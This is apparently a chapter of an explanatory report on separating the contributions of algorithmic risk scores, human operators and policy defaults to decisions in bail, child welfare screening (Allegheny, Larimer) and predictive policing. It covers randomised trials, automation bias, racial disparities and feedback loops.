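The fall of 1.74 points could easily be chance. The margin of error from the raw counts is about 7 points either way, so the true change could be a useful improvement or a serious deterioration. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjust for differences between the people in each half and find no significant change in errors for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates.

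The argument also depends on the scores affecting defendants' behaviour only through the judge's choice of bond. It would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and this changed the defendant's behaviour. It could also fail if the scores influenced other conditions of release, such as monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out.

### Would the recommendation have done better alone?

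The trial had no hearings in which the recommendation took effect automatically. But the clerks calculated the scores even when they withheld them, so we know where the recommendation differed from the judge's decision. In the half with the scores hidden, the two agreed in 659 cases, so replacing the judge with the recommendation would have changed nothing in those cases. In another 195, the recommendation was cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so we can see how those people behaved. In the remaining 89, the judge set cash bail against the recommendation, so we can't see how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

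If 10 of the 195 committed a violent crime, which is about the average rate for people on signature bonds, then the judge was wrong about 10 people and the recommendation about 185, a difference of 175. Even if the recommendation was right about all 89 unknown cases, it made 86 more errors than the judge. If it was wrong about all of them, it made 264 more.

The average rate of new crimes of any kind is about 30%, so suppose that 58 of the 195 committed one. The recommendation then made 79 more errors than the judge in the known cases. Including the other 89 cases, it made between 10 fewer and 168 more, so we can't tell which was better.

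Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate bounds on the same principle, but they use the actual outcomes and both halves of the trial, which makes their bounds narrower. Their bounds show that automatically following the recommendation would have meant substantially more needless bail. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better as long as a miss is no more than about 2.9 times as bad as needless bail. Many people would put the ratio higher, and for them the trial doesn't settle which was better. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss. The recommendation was not clearly better at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1.

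This comparison doesn't show whether the scores or the county's formula was at fault. With the scores hidden, the recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge chose it in 25%. A more lenient formula would have led to less needless bail with the same scores, but the trial used only one formula.

Because the method needs only a recommendation for each case, researchers can also use old trial data to test newer tools. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and found that it too would have set far more needless bail than the judge.

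They also looked for cases in which showing the judge the PSA would help. Their best rule was to show it only when the violence flag was present and both other scores were fairly high. This would have reduced errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Other ways to compare

An organisation that can't randomise the display has other options, but they answer different questions.

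| Design | What it compares | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised display | Cases with the score shown and hidden | The effect of showing the score |
| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below the threshold | The effect of a flag on borderline cases |
| Silent deployment | Hidden scores and the operators' own decisions | Where the tool and the operators disagree |
| Before-and-after study | Periods before and after the tool's introduction | The combined effect of everything that changed |
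| Factorial trial | Every combination of threshold and display | The effect of each, and their interaction |

Regression discontinuity compares very similar cases that are treated differently because they fall on either side of a threshold. Suppose the office's threshold is 70. Screeners investigate 10% of cases that score 69 and 60% of cases that score 70, and harm occurs in 6% of the cases that score 69 and 4% of those that score 70. Per 100 cases, the flag has then led to 50 more investigations and prevented two harms, so about one in 25 of the extra investigations prevented a harm. This assumes that the flag affects harm only through investigations.

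The result measures the effect of the flag, not of the model, because the same model produced both scores. If pupils just over a cut-off in Wisconsin's school early warning systems did no better than pupils just under it, for example, the predictions might still be excellent, because the schools might have ignored the warnings or had no useful help to offer. The result also applies only near the threshold. Among cases that score 95, investigations might prevent far more harm, or screeners might investigate with or without a flag.

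The design also works only if staff cannot choose which side of the threshold a case falls on. If they adjust the inputs to get a preferred result, as one Australian assessor described, cases just above and just below the threshold are no longer alike.

In silent deployment, the organisation runs the tool and records its output but shows it to nobody. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers can know what the tool would have recommended even when operators never saw it. Dane County's clerks withheld the tool's output in this way in half of the cases. Silent deployment can reveal a fault before it harms anyone, and because nobody acts on the scores, they can't change the outcomes researchers use to test them. The selective labels problem remains, because operators still make their own decisions.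 Silent deployment also can't show how operators would respond to the tool.

Before-and-after studies are the easiest to do but the hardest to interpret. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe four studies of bail reforms that included the PSA. In two of them, release without bail rose by 20 and 11 percentage points with no matching change in missed court dates or new crimes. In the third, missed court dates fell from 30% to 24% and new crimes from 20% to 15%. In the fourth, release without bail rose only temporarily, and missed court dates increased in the longer run. The results may differ because the tool worked differently in different places, but the PSA was only one part of each reform, and crime, policing and the courts' workload may also have changed over the same period.

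Randomising a package of changes doesn't by itself show what each part did. Ben-Michael and colleagues also cite an earlier trial that combined a simple risk tool with telephone reminders. The share of defendants released without bail rose from 14% to 60%, with no significant change in missed court dates. That is an impressive result for the package, but the reminders may have prevented missed dates that the extra releases would otherwise have caused.

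A factorial trial separates the effects of a tool's parts by randomising each one. Suppose the screening office can turn automatic referral for possible investigation on or off for cases above its threshold, and can show screeners the score or hide it. The office tries all four combinations and counts needless investigations per 1,000 families in which nothing is wrong. The numbers in this example are invented.

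| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 30 | 35 |
| Looser threshold | 70 | 110 |

Lowering the threshold adds 40 needless investigations if screeners can't see the score and 75 if they can. Showing the score adds 5 at the strict threshold and 40 at the looser one. Each factor's Shapley value is the average of its two effects, so the threshold accounts for 57.5 of the 80 extra investigations in the bottom right cell and the display for 22.5. A trial that varied only the display would have missed most of the harm, and if run only at the strict threshold, it would have made the display look almost harmless.

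The office would have to randomise teams or weeks here, not individual cases. Too many flags might lead screeners to stop reading files, and the trial would miss that effect if each screener handled cases from both thresholds, because the screener's total workload would be the same for all of them.

### How operators change with exposure

In Dane County, the same judge saw the scores in some cases and not in others. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts may start to assess cases the way the formula does, even without a printout, or may learn to ignore the formula. Imai and colleagues tested whether showing the scores in one case affected later decisions and found no sign that it did, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

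A review of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over time. It recommends measuring four separate effects. For example, screeners might make the right decision in 80% of cases before they have ever used the tool, 86% when they first see a score, 82% after a year of regular use, and 76% if the office then takes the tool away.

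| Effect | Comparison | Example, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use with no use | 86 − 80 = +6 |
| Habituation | Regular use with first use | 82 − 86 = −4 |
| Global | Regular use with no use | 82 − 80 = +2 |
| Skilling | Withdrawal after regular use with no use | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the first two. An office that measured only the global effect would see a small benefit and miss that most of the initial gain had gone. The cause of that loss could be automation bias or its opposite, a habit of dismissing alerts. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing operators to find out which. It would also help to look at cases in which the tool was wrong, whether someone planted the error or it happened by accident, as with a fault in the Allegheny tool's scores.

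The skilling effect complicates the reference case because "without the tool" can mean that the office never had it or that the office has just lost it. For example, the tool might break down for a day and a screener might miss a child in danger. A screener who had never relied on the tool might have noticed the danger. If so, the year of regular use is a cause of the harm, even though the tool was not running that day. An inquiry has to specify which comparison it is making.

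Trials like Dane County's, which randomise each decision, can give the wrong answer when operators adapt. Wang and Baiocchi credit Raji and Liu (2025) with showing how the design of a trial, the operators' cognitive biases and the influence of earlier cases on later ones can combine to distort the result. They then calculate the error for several simple models of behaviour. In one, operators agree with the tool more and more as they see more of its recommendations. In a long trial, the estimate of the tool's effect on the share of correct decisions is then off by

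−(1 − p) × (2μ − 1) × β,

where p is the share of decisions made with the tool, μ is the share of its recommendations that are correct, and β is the increase in agreement that comes from constant exposure.

Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and its recommendation at first raises agreement by 10 percentage points. Constant exposure adds another 20. Using the tool for every case would then raise the share of correct decisions by (0.9 − 0.1) × 30, or 24 points. In a trial that shows the recommendation in half the cases, operators get half the exposure, which adds only 10 points of agreement instead of 20. The measured effect is therefore 0.8 × 20, or 16 points, which understates the benefit by a third. Growing reliance helps in this model only because the tool is usually right, since operators would follow its mistakes just as readily.

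If false alerts gradually lead operators to ignore the tool, the trial instead makes the tool look better than it will turn out to be. Operators see fewer false alerts in the trial than they would in normal use, so they keep paying attention for longer. A hospital that relied on such a trial could introduce an alert in good faith and later find nurses ignoring it.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is to randomise operators instead of decisions and stagger when they have the tool. Some operators always have it and some never do. Others start using it on different dates, and the rest have it from the beginning but lose it on different dates. At any point in the trial, the comparison group is the operators who have never used the tool. Comparing them with operators who have just started using it gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with operators who have just lost it gives the skilling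 effect. A trial with five periods needs ten schedules. If operators influence one another, the trial may have to assign whole sites to each schedule.

The main drawback is that the staggered design needs many operators. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, it estimated the global effect more accurately than simple randomisation only with at least about 175 operators when exposure had a strong influence, and at least about 3,700 when the influence was weak. The screening office, with between one and six screeners, couldn't run such a trial alone. A developer that sells the same tool to many agencies might be able to organise one across all of them.

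## In child welfare screening, what did the scores, the screeners and the rules each contribute?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, never ran a randomised trial of its child welfare tool, but researchers have studied it in several other ways. One team found that screeners narrowed a racial gap that the algorithm would have produced by itself, while another found that the algorithm narrowed a racial gap in the screeners' decisions. These findings can both be right, because the teams compared the same decisions with different alternatives.

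The county began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 and still uses it. State law requires staff to investigate reports that allege abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, staff can investigate or close the case. A call screener gathers information, runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. Investigators never see the score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), so the tool affects families mainly by changing which reports staff investigate.

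Before 2016, screeners could look up a family's records but had no score summarizing them. The county says screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones. These figures are evidence of poor decisions only if the score is a good guide to who needs an investigation.

### What the score predicts

The tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years. It converts this into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5% of the children in the data used to test the model. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted risk is in the top 5%, but fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed the higher of the two scores. The county dropped the second prediction because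 a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

Removal is an action officials take, and it isn't the same as harm. If caseworkers watch one of two equally dangerous families more closely, that family may be more likely to lose a child, and the model will learn to give such families higher scores. The tool also influences which families are investigated, so it helps produce the removals that people later use to judge its accuracy. Yet the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

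That description claims too much, but the risk of removal from home is a reasonable proxy for harm. In a Colorado county that tried a similar tool, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds doctors associate with maltreatment.

### The defaults, and when they changed

Scores at either end of the scale trigger a default. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still close it after documenting the reasons. Later versions apply a "high-risk protocol" if any child in the household scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16. The screener then sees that label instead of a number.

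The default for low scores came later. When it applies, the software recommends closing the report, although staff can investigate without special approval. According to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), the default began in November 2018 and at first applied if every score was below 10 and every child was over 11. The developers expected it to cover only 4% of reports. In October 2019, the county extended it to scores of up to 12, provided that every child was at least 7.

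Suppose someone reports a family with children aged 8 and 13, and the higher of their scores is 11. In September 2019, the screener would have seen the score and no recommendation. Two months later, the default would have been to close the report. If the screener closed it and one of the children was harmed, the rule change might be a cause, even though the score would have been the same on both dates.

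Staff often depart from the defaults. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that between August 2016 and May 2018 supervisors closed the reports of 21% of the children with a mandatory flag. But in interviews that the county summarises, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. They also didn't know which data it used or how it weighted them, and some reran it with slightly different inputs to find out.

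### One score for a whole household

The tool scores every child in a household but shows the screener only the highest score, or a label based partly on it. The ACLU audit, carried out with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, gives the example of an invented family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report concerns the five-year-old, but the family falls under the high-risk protocol because of the eldest child's score.

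If staff follow the default and the investigation needlessly harms the family, the model's estimate for the 15-year-old may still have been sound. Showing the score of the child named in the report, or setting the threshold at 19, would have avoided the default. A supervisor could also have overridden it. If staff would have closed the report without the default, the display rule, the threshold and the supervisor's decision not to override were each but-for causes of the harm.

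Using the highest score among a household's children raises the number of households classified as high-risk. By construction, about 15% of children score 18 or more. If the scores of three siblings were independent, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings usually have similar scores, so the true figure is between 15% and 39%.

The rule also affects racial groups differently. The auditors found that individual Black and non-Black children were about equally likely to receive each score, except at the two extremes. But the household protocol labeled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households. This difference remained among households of the same size, so the number of children alone does not explain it.

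The county can reasonably defend considering every child's score. Its staff must assess every child in a reported household, whoever the caller was worried about, and ignoring the 15-year-old's score could mean missing a child in danger. But that isn't a reason to show the screener only one number. The Colorado tool listed each child's score and highlighted the highest.

A household's score can rise because one of its members was once on juvenile probation. Reports about Black households involved such a record 27% of the time, compared with 9% for other households. When the auditors retrained the model without the probation records, its AUC (the probability that it ranks a child who was later removed above one who wasn't) fell from 0.739 to 0.737. Among families with such a record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. Including the records added almost nothing to accuracy by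 the developers' own measure, but it affected which families were labelled high risk.

Mental health records had a similar effect. The auditors found pairs of people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a record of using public behavioural health services. Parents who pay for private therapy probably have no such record. Having one raised the score by up to three points, enough to take a child from 15 to the threshold of 18.

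These were decisions by the developers and the county, and no screener could undo them for a particular family except by overriding the result.

### When the scores were wrong

For about the first year and a half, some of the scores were wrong. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could miss part of a family's history. Most of the scores shown were still correct or close to it. The fault created a natural experiment, because researchers could later calculate the correct score and compare it with the one staff had seen.

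*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners often recognised when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. The investigations seem to have been justified, since more than half of the underestimated families whom staff investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

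Screeners could do this because they had heard the allegation and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the possibility that someone hired later might have less practice reading the raw records and might trust a low score more, but they had no data on this. The experiment tested only one kind of error. If the model had given too little weight to a correctly recorded fact, screeners would have found no such contradiction between the score and the records.

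If a screener closed a report whose score was too low, the scoring fault would be a cause of any resulting harm, provided the correct score would have led to an investigation. But colleagues usually caught such errors, so the information needed to catch this one may well have been in the file. The county's error therefore doesn't automatically excuse the screener.

The results for scores that were too high are less reassuring. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that displayed a mandatory flag and 57% of those that displayed one by mistake. The lower figure shows some ability to spot false flags, but it doesn't show what staff would have done with the same families if no flag had appeared.

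A later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, also with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, addresses this with a statistical model that adjusts for the correct score, the type of allegation and the individual screener. A mistaken flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. The families concerned were less likely than similar families to receive services afterwards, which suggests that some of the investigations were unnecessary. This would be automation bias, and it appeared where closing a report required a supervisor's approval.

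If staff would have investigated half of these families without the flag, multiplying the odds by 2.4 raises that share to 71%. If the flag also never deterred an investigation, it would have caused about 30% of the investigations of wrongly flagged families. But the estimate rests on only 41 reports, and the result (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01. The fault was also not random, so families with a mistaken flag may have differed from the others in ways the model does not account for. The evidence that staff caught low scores is much stronger than the evidence that they deferred to false flags.

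### Did the number or the flag change decisions?

The tool changed whom staff investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which reports from before its introduction would have received a mandatory flag. Staff had investigated 58% of those reports, whereas they investigated 71% of the reports that received the flag after the tool was introduced. The overall rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has capacity for. Staff therefore investigated more high-scoring families and fewer others.

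It is harder to say whether the score or the default caused this. Fogliato and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. Across scores from 1 to 20, decisions followed the score no more closely than before. But the odds of an investigation roughly tripled for reports that qualified for the flag, relative to those that didn't. This suggests the county's rule changed behaviour more than the score did, although in a further check the score also seemed to matter among high-scoring reports.

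The faulty scores are evidence against the flag having caused the increase in investigations. Some reports that qualified for a flag didn't display one, and staff investigated them just as often as those that did. If the flag had caused the increase, staff should have investigated these reports less often. Fogliato and colleagues note that most of them still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that using the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. Alternatively, these families may have been in more danger than others with the same correct score, and screeners may have been able to tell. The families were indeed more likely to receive services after an investigation. Under either explanation, the flag could still have had an effect, but its size would remain unknown.

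### Two findings about race

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions with those that would have followed from the algorithm's scores alone. For the scores alone, they assumed that every child in a report scoring 15 or more would be investigated, and nobody else. Under that rule, 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points.

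The researchers chose the cut-off of 15 because the display changed from "medium" to "high" risk at that score, and because it would have led to roughly as many investigations as actually took place. It produces the second-largest racial gap of any cut-off from 10 to 20, but the gap in the staff's decisions was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off in that range.

Staff achieved this while overriding the algorithm for both Black and white families. They closed reports on 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children against the algorithm's hypothetical decision. In interviews, they described looking at the whole situation and allowing for what they saw as the tool's limits. The algorithm was better than staff at predicting the outcomes its developers had trained it on, but staff were mostly trying to decide something else, such as whether the present allegation called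 for a visit.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because nobody designed the tool to work without people. Before the study appeared, the county had also said that it never lets the tool decide alone. This is a good reason not to blame the algorithm for a 20-point gap that no family experienced. The comparison still helps measure what the operators contributed, and it shows what might happen if the county automated screening to save money, as some critics fear.

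Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction, using reports from 2010 to 2020. The overall racial gap in investigations fell from 10.9 points to 8.9. In the highest-scoring tenth of reports, it fell from 10.6 points to 1.8. This larger drop appears to be mainly because staff investigated more of the white families with high scores.

Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool under contract to the county. They disclose this and say that the county did not commission the study. Their interest in the result is a reason to check it against other studies, whose findings so far are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues, who had data only up to December 2017, found that the gap hadn't changed. A Stanford University evaluation, which the county commissioned, found a 32% reduction in the gap that was not statistically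 significant.

The table sets the findings side by side. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Study | Alternative | Gap under the alternative | Gap with staff using the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Algorithm alone | 20 | 9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 11.3 | 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Algorithm alone | 15 | 9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Staff before the tool | 9 | 9 |
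| Rittenhouse and colleagues, all reports | Staff before the tool | 10.9 | 8.9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, highest scores | Staff before the tool | 10.6 | 1.8 |

The studies' findings conflict less than their titles and summaries suggest. The staff narrowed the gap by 6 to 11 points compared with the algorithm alone, while the tool narrowed the overall gap by about 2 points or not at all compared with the staff alone. People defending the screeners will cite the first comparison and people defending the software will cite the second, without having to dispute each other's figures.

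We can't calculate how to divide the remaining 9 points between the staff and the algorithm. Calculating a Shapley value would require knowing the gap when reports are screened with neither, and no such screening method exists. An inquiry could define one as a baseline, such as choosing families at random, but nobody is proposing that as a standard of care.

The fall from 10.6 to 1.8 is also weaker evidence of the scores' effect than it first appears, because the highest-scoring tenth consists mostly of reports for which the default was to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the protocol probably played an important part. If the county had displayed the same scores without a default, the gap might have narrowed much less. Much of the credit may therefore belong to the policy choice to set a default, and so may the blame for any needless investigations it caused.

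### Did families come to less harm?

A smaller racial gap doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Investigating more white families protected their children if those families needed help, but otherwise it spread needless investigations more evenly. Rittenhouse and colleagues say their study can't determine which happened.

They report that, among investigated families, the gap between Black and white families in removals within three months shrank by about 3 points, or roughly three quarters. Since investigators didn't see the scores, the mix of families reaching them must have changed. One explanation is that the tool found Black children in danger earlier, when help at home could still keep the family together. Another is that it flagged Black families at low risk of removal whom staff would otherwise have left alone. Both would reduce the removal rate among the Black families investigated,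 but the first would be a benefit and the second a harm.

Before-and-after studies of the county differ on the direction of some changes. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the probability of investigators opening a case for services rose by 8.8 percentage points, while the Stanford evaluation found that it fell by 8 points, or 20%. In its summary of that evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services notes that cases opened after allegations of abuse fell by 18.4%, although staff must investigate all such allegations and the tool plays no part in choosing them. Something else probably caused most of the fall. The Stanford team's later period, October 2019 to March 2021, included the start of the pandemic, and the county says the evaluation's results reflect the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

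According to the same summary, repeat reports within six months fell, while they rose in the comparison group, the families with abuse allegations. That difference is better evidence of a benefit. But a repeat report requires someone to call the hotline again, and a child can be harmed without anyone calling.

### A trial of scores without a default

The Colorado study avoids several of these problems. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a county that Allegheny's research summary identifies as Larimer. From November 2020 to March 2022, a computer assigned each reported household to one of two groups, and staff could see the algorithm's scores for only one of them. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

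The county's procedure differed from Allegheny's in ways that matter for attribution. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report, could consult the score, and had to agree on a decision. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the discussions when it was available. No score triggered a default decision. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving people a prediction and leaving the decision to them.

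Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which don't depend on the child welfare agency's own decisions. They combined six measures, including injuries, urgent admissions and drug-related visits, into one index. Access to the scores lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children the agency removed from home during the trial than for the other children.

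Injury admissions were 21% lower when staff saw the scores, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17 in the group without scores. This result was less certain (p = 0.068), with a margin of error from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. If the estimate is right, showing staff the scores would have prevented about one in five of the injury admissions in the group without them. We can't tell from this average which children the scores would have protected.

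There are other reasons for caution. Grimon and Mills registered the six hospital measures in advance but not their method of combining them, although other methods gave similar results. They found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, and the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. They also work within a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, and Vaithianathan's centre built the Colorado tool. Random assignment and outside hospital data limit how much these ties could have influenced the result.

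Surprisingly, the benefit seems to have come from staff making better choices about which children to investigate. Staff who could see the scores didn't carry out more investigations, and at every level of predicted risk they were about as likely to investigate as staff who couldn't.

The main evidence comes from the children whose reports staff closed without investigation. Random assignment made the children whose reports were screened with the scores available similar at the start to those screened with the scores hidden. If the children with closed reports in one group later suffered less harm, the staff must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the scores were available, though the difference was only marginally significant. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when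 the scores were available, compared with 6% when they were hidden.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Staff who could see the scores were somewhat more likely to mention siblings, custody and changes over time. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. One interpretation is that the score summed up the family's past, which left the team more time to consider how the new allegation fitted into it. A child with a long history and a score of 20 may gain little from another visit if the agency has just made one. Of the children with that score, 30% had been through an investigation in the previous year.

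The value of the score may not have mattered, because seeing any number might have reminded staff to think about the family's history. For 11% of children in the score group, staff tried to look up the score but found it temporarily unavailable. These children's outcomes resembled those of the group without scores, which is some evidence against a pure reminder effect. But staff saw no number at all for these children, so a less accurate number might still have worked as well as the real score.

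These results make overrides harder to judge. Suppose a Colorado team saw a score of 19, closed the report, and the child was later injured. The high score alone wouldn't show that closing the report was a mistake, though a lawyer might argue that the team ignored a clear warning. The trial suggests that the score helped partly because staff did not treat it as an instruction. An inquiry would therefore have to examine what the team knew about the allegation and whether another visit was likely to help.

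The trial provides little evidence about race, because only 170 of the children were Black. When staff did not see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children. The difference almost vanished when staff saw the scores. Some categories in this comparison contained as few as 23 children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The scores also appeared to reduce differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software problem.

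The Allegheny County government cites the Colorado trial in support of tools like its own. That is fair as evidence for the value of the scores, but the trial didn't test Allegheny's defaults. Grimon and Mills used a simulation to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had decided alone or if high scores had made an investigation compulsory, because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which no person made the decision. They concluded that staff with access to the scores probably did better. Allegheny could test its own rule more directly by showing the score in every case and randomising whether a score of 18 or more also triggers the default.

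## In predictive policing and face matching, what leads to a wrongful stop or arrest?

Police forecasts, like Allegheny County's scores, pick out people or places for attention. But police produce many of the records used to build the forecasts, which makes it harder to separate a model's errors from an officer's. Face matching is easier to analyse because the organisation sets an explicit threshold.

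### A list of people

In 2013 the Chicago Police Department piloted its Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people a model estimated to be at the highest risk of gun violence. The department gave the names to district commanders so they could step in before anyone was shot. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. Because the department had not chosen the 426 at random, the study compared them with a group of statistically similar people who were not on the list.

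People on the list were no more or less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Saunders and colleagues interviewed police leaders and sat in on meetings, and found that commanders had received very little practical direction on what to do with the names. The department had set a threshold (the top 426) without deciding what action should follow. The first result therefore doesn't show that the model predicted badly, because even a perfect list would prevent nothing if nobody knew how to use it.

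The rise in arrests is harder to interpret. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers used the list to look for suspects after a shooting, although its purpose was prevention. This helped to solve crimes if those suspects were guilty, but if they were innocent, a risk score drew them into the investigation. The people on the list may also have been more dangerous than the comparison group in some way the researchers couldn't measure, in which case the list may not have caused the extra arrests. Counting arrests can't distinguish these explanations, but following the cases to conviction or dismissal would help.

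The department replied that the study had tested an early version of the model, which it had since replaced. That is a fair defence of the later models, but commanders would still need guidance on how to treat the people on the list, even with a better model. Chicago stopped using the list in 2019.

### Forecasts of places

Other software predicts where crime will happen. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), an investigation copublished with Wired, tested forecasts that the company Geolitica (formerly PredPol) made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Of 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018, fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults, and 0.1% for burglaries.

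These figures cover only places that officers did not patrol. The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) excludes patrolled places because Geolitica says that patrols deter crime. If an officer visited a predicted location and nothing happened, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have prevented the crime. Plainfield was the only city that supplied patrol data for a long enough period. The exclusion is sensible, but it could make the software look less accurate than it is if officers tended to visit the places where crime was most likely.

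The forecasts could still have been useful despite a low success rate, because burglaries are rare in any one small area on any one day. If a randomly chosen area had a 0.1% chance of a matching crime, forecasts that were right 0.4% of the time would be right four times as often as random picks, which might be good enough for choosing a patrol route.

More than 99% of these forecasts were wrong, so being in a predicted location is almost no evidence against anyone and falls far short of justifying a stop. If an officer stops someone there mainly because of the forecast, the forecast may be a but-for cause of the stop, but the serious mistake is the officer's, or that of whoever told the officer to treat the forecast as grounds for suspicion.

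### How patrols become predictions

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of crime. Police have patrolled North more, so the records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. Each month the software uses the records to assign 100 patrols. Half of the patrols in each district find a crime.

If the software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and that district is North, all 100 patrols go there in the first month and find 50 crimes. The software then assigns the next month's patrols using records that include those 50 crimes.

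| | Recorded in North | Recorded in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After 1 month | 110 | 40 | 73% |
| After 2 months | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| After 10 months | 560 | 40 | 93% |

The true share is 50% throughout, but the software appears to work because officers find crime where it sends them and record none in the district they no longer visit.

A milder rule would send patrols in proportion to recorded crime. In the first month, 60 patrols would find 30 crimes in North and 40 would find 20 in South, bringing the records to 90 and 60, so North's share would stay at 60%. The original error wouldn't grow, but new data would never correct it.

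*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) uses a mathematical model to prove why such systems can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. In the model, the severity of the problem depends on how much crime rates differ between areas. The paper also finds that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop without removing it. Suppose residents of each district in the invented town report 25 crimes a month, whether or not police are there. Under the rule that sends every patrol to one district, North now gains 75 records a month and South gains 25, so North's recorded share approaches 75% instead of 100%.

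Ensign and colleagues show that changing the data fed to the software can stop the loop without changing the software. In the town, a simple correction would be to divide the crimes patrols find in each district by the number of patrols sent there. Under the milder rule, this gives 30/60 in North and 20/40 in South, correctly showing equal rates. The correction needs some patrols in both districts, and it adjusts only for how often officers visit. If officers in North search people whom officers in South would leave alone, they will find more crime per patrol, and the software will still rate North as worse.

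In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. It would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes a feedback loop in which arrests made by acting on such forecasts become training data and lead to more policing of the same areas. However, Lum and Isaac's study was a simulation, and PredPol said it did not use its software to predict drug crimes. The loop should be weaker for burglary, which victims often report themselves.

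### Why the shares break down

Suppose that in the tenth month an officer in North wrongly stops a resident who would not have met a patrol if the town had divided its patrols evenly. An inquiry might try to split the harm between the model and the police, as in the earlier calculation with Shapley values. In that calculation, we assumed that we could change one part without changing the others. Here we can't, because different policing in earlier years would have produced different records, and so a different model.

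The forecast reflects both the police's past conduct and the developer's decision to train the system on records that depend on where police go. An inquiry that attributes the whole forecast to the developer blames the developer for what the police did, while tracing every error back to the patrols ignores the developer's decision to use those records.

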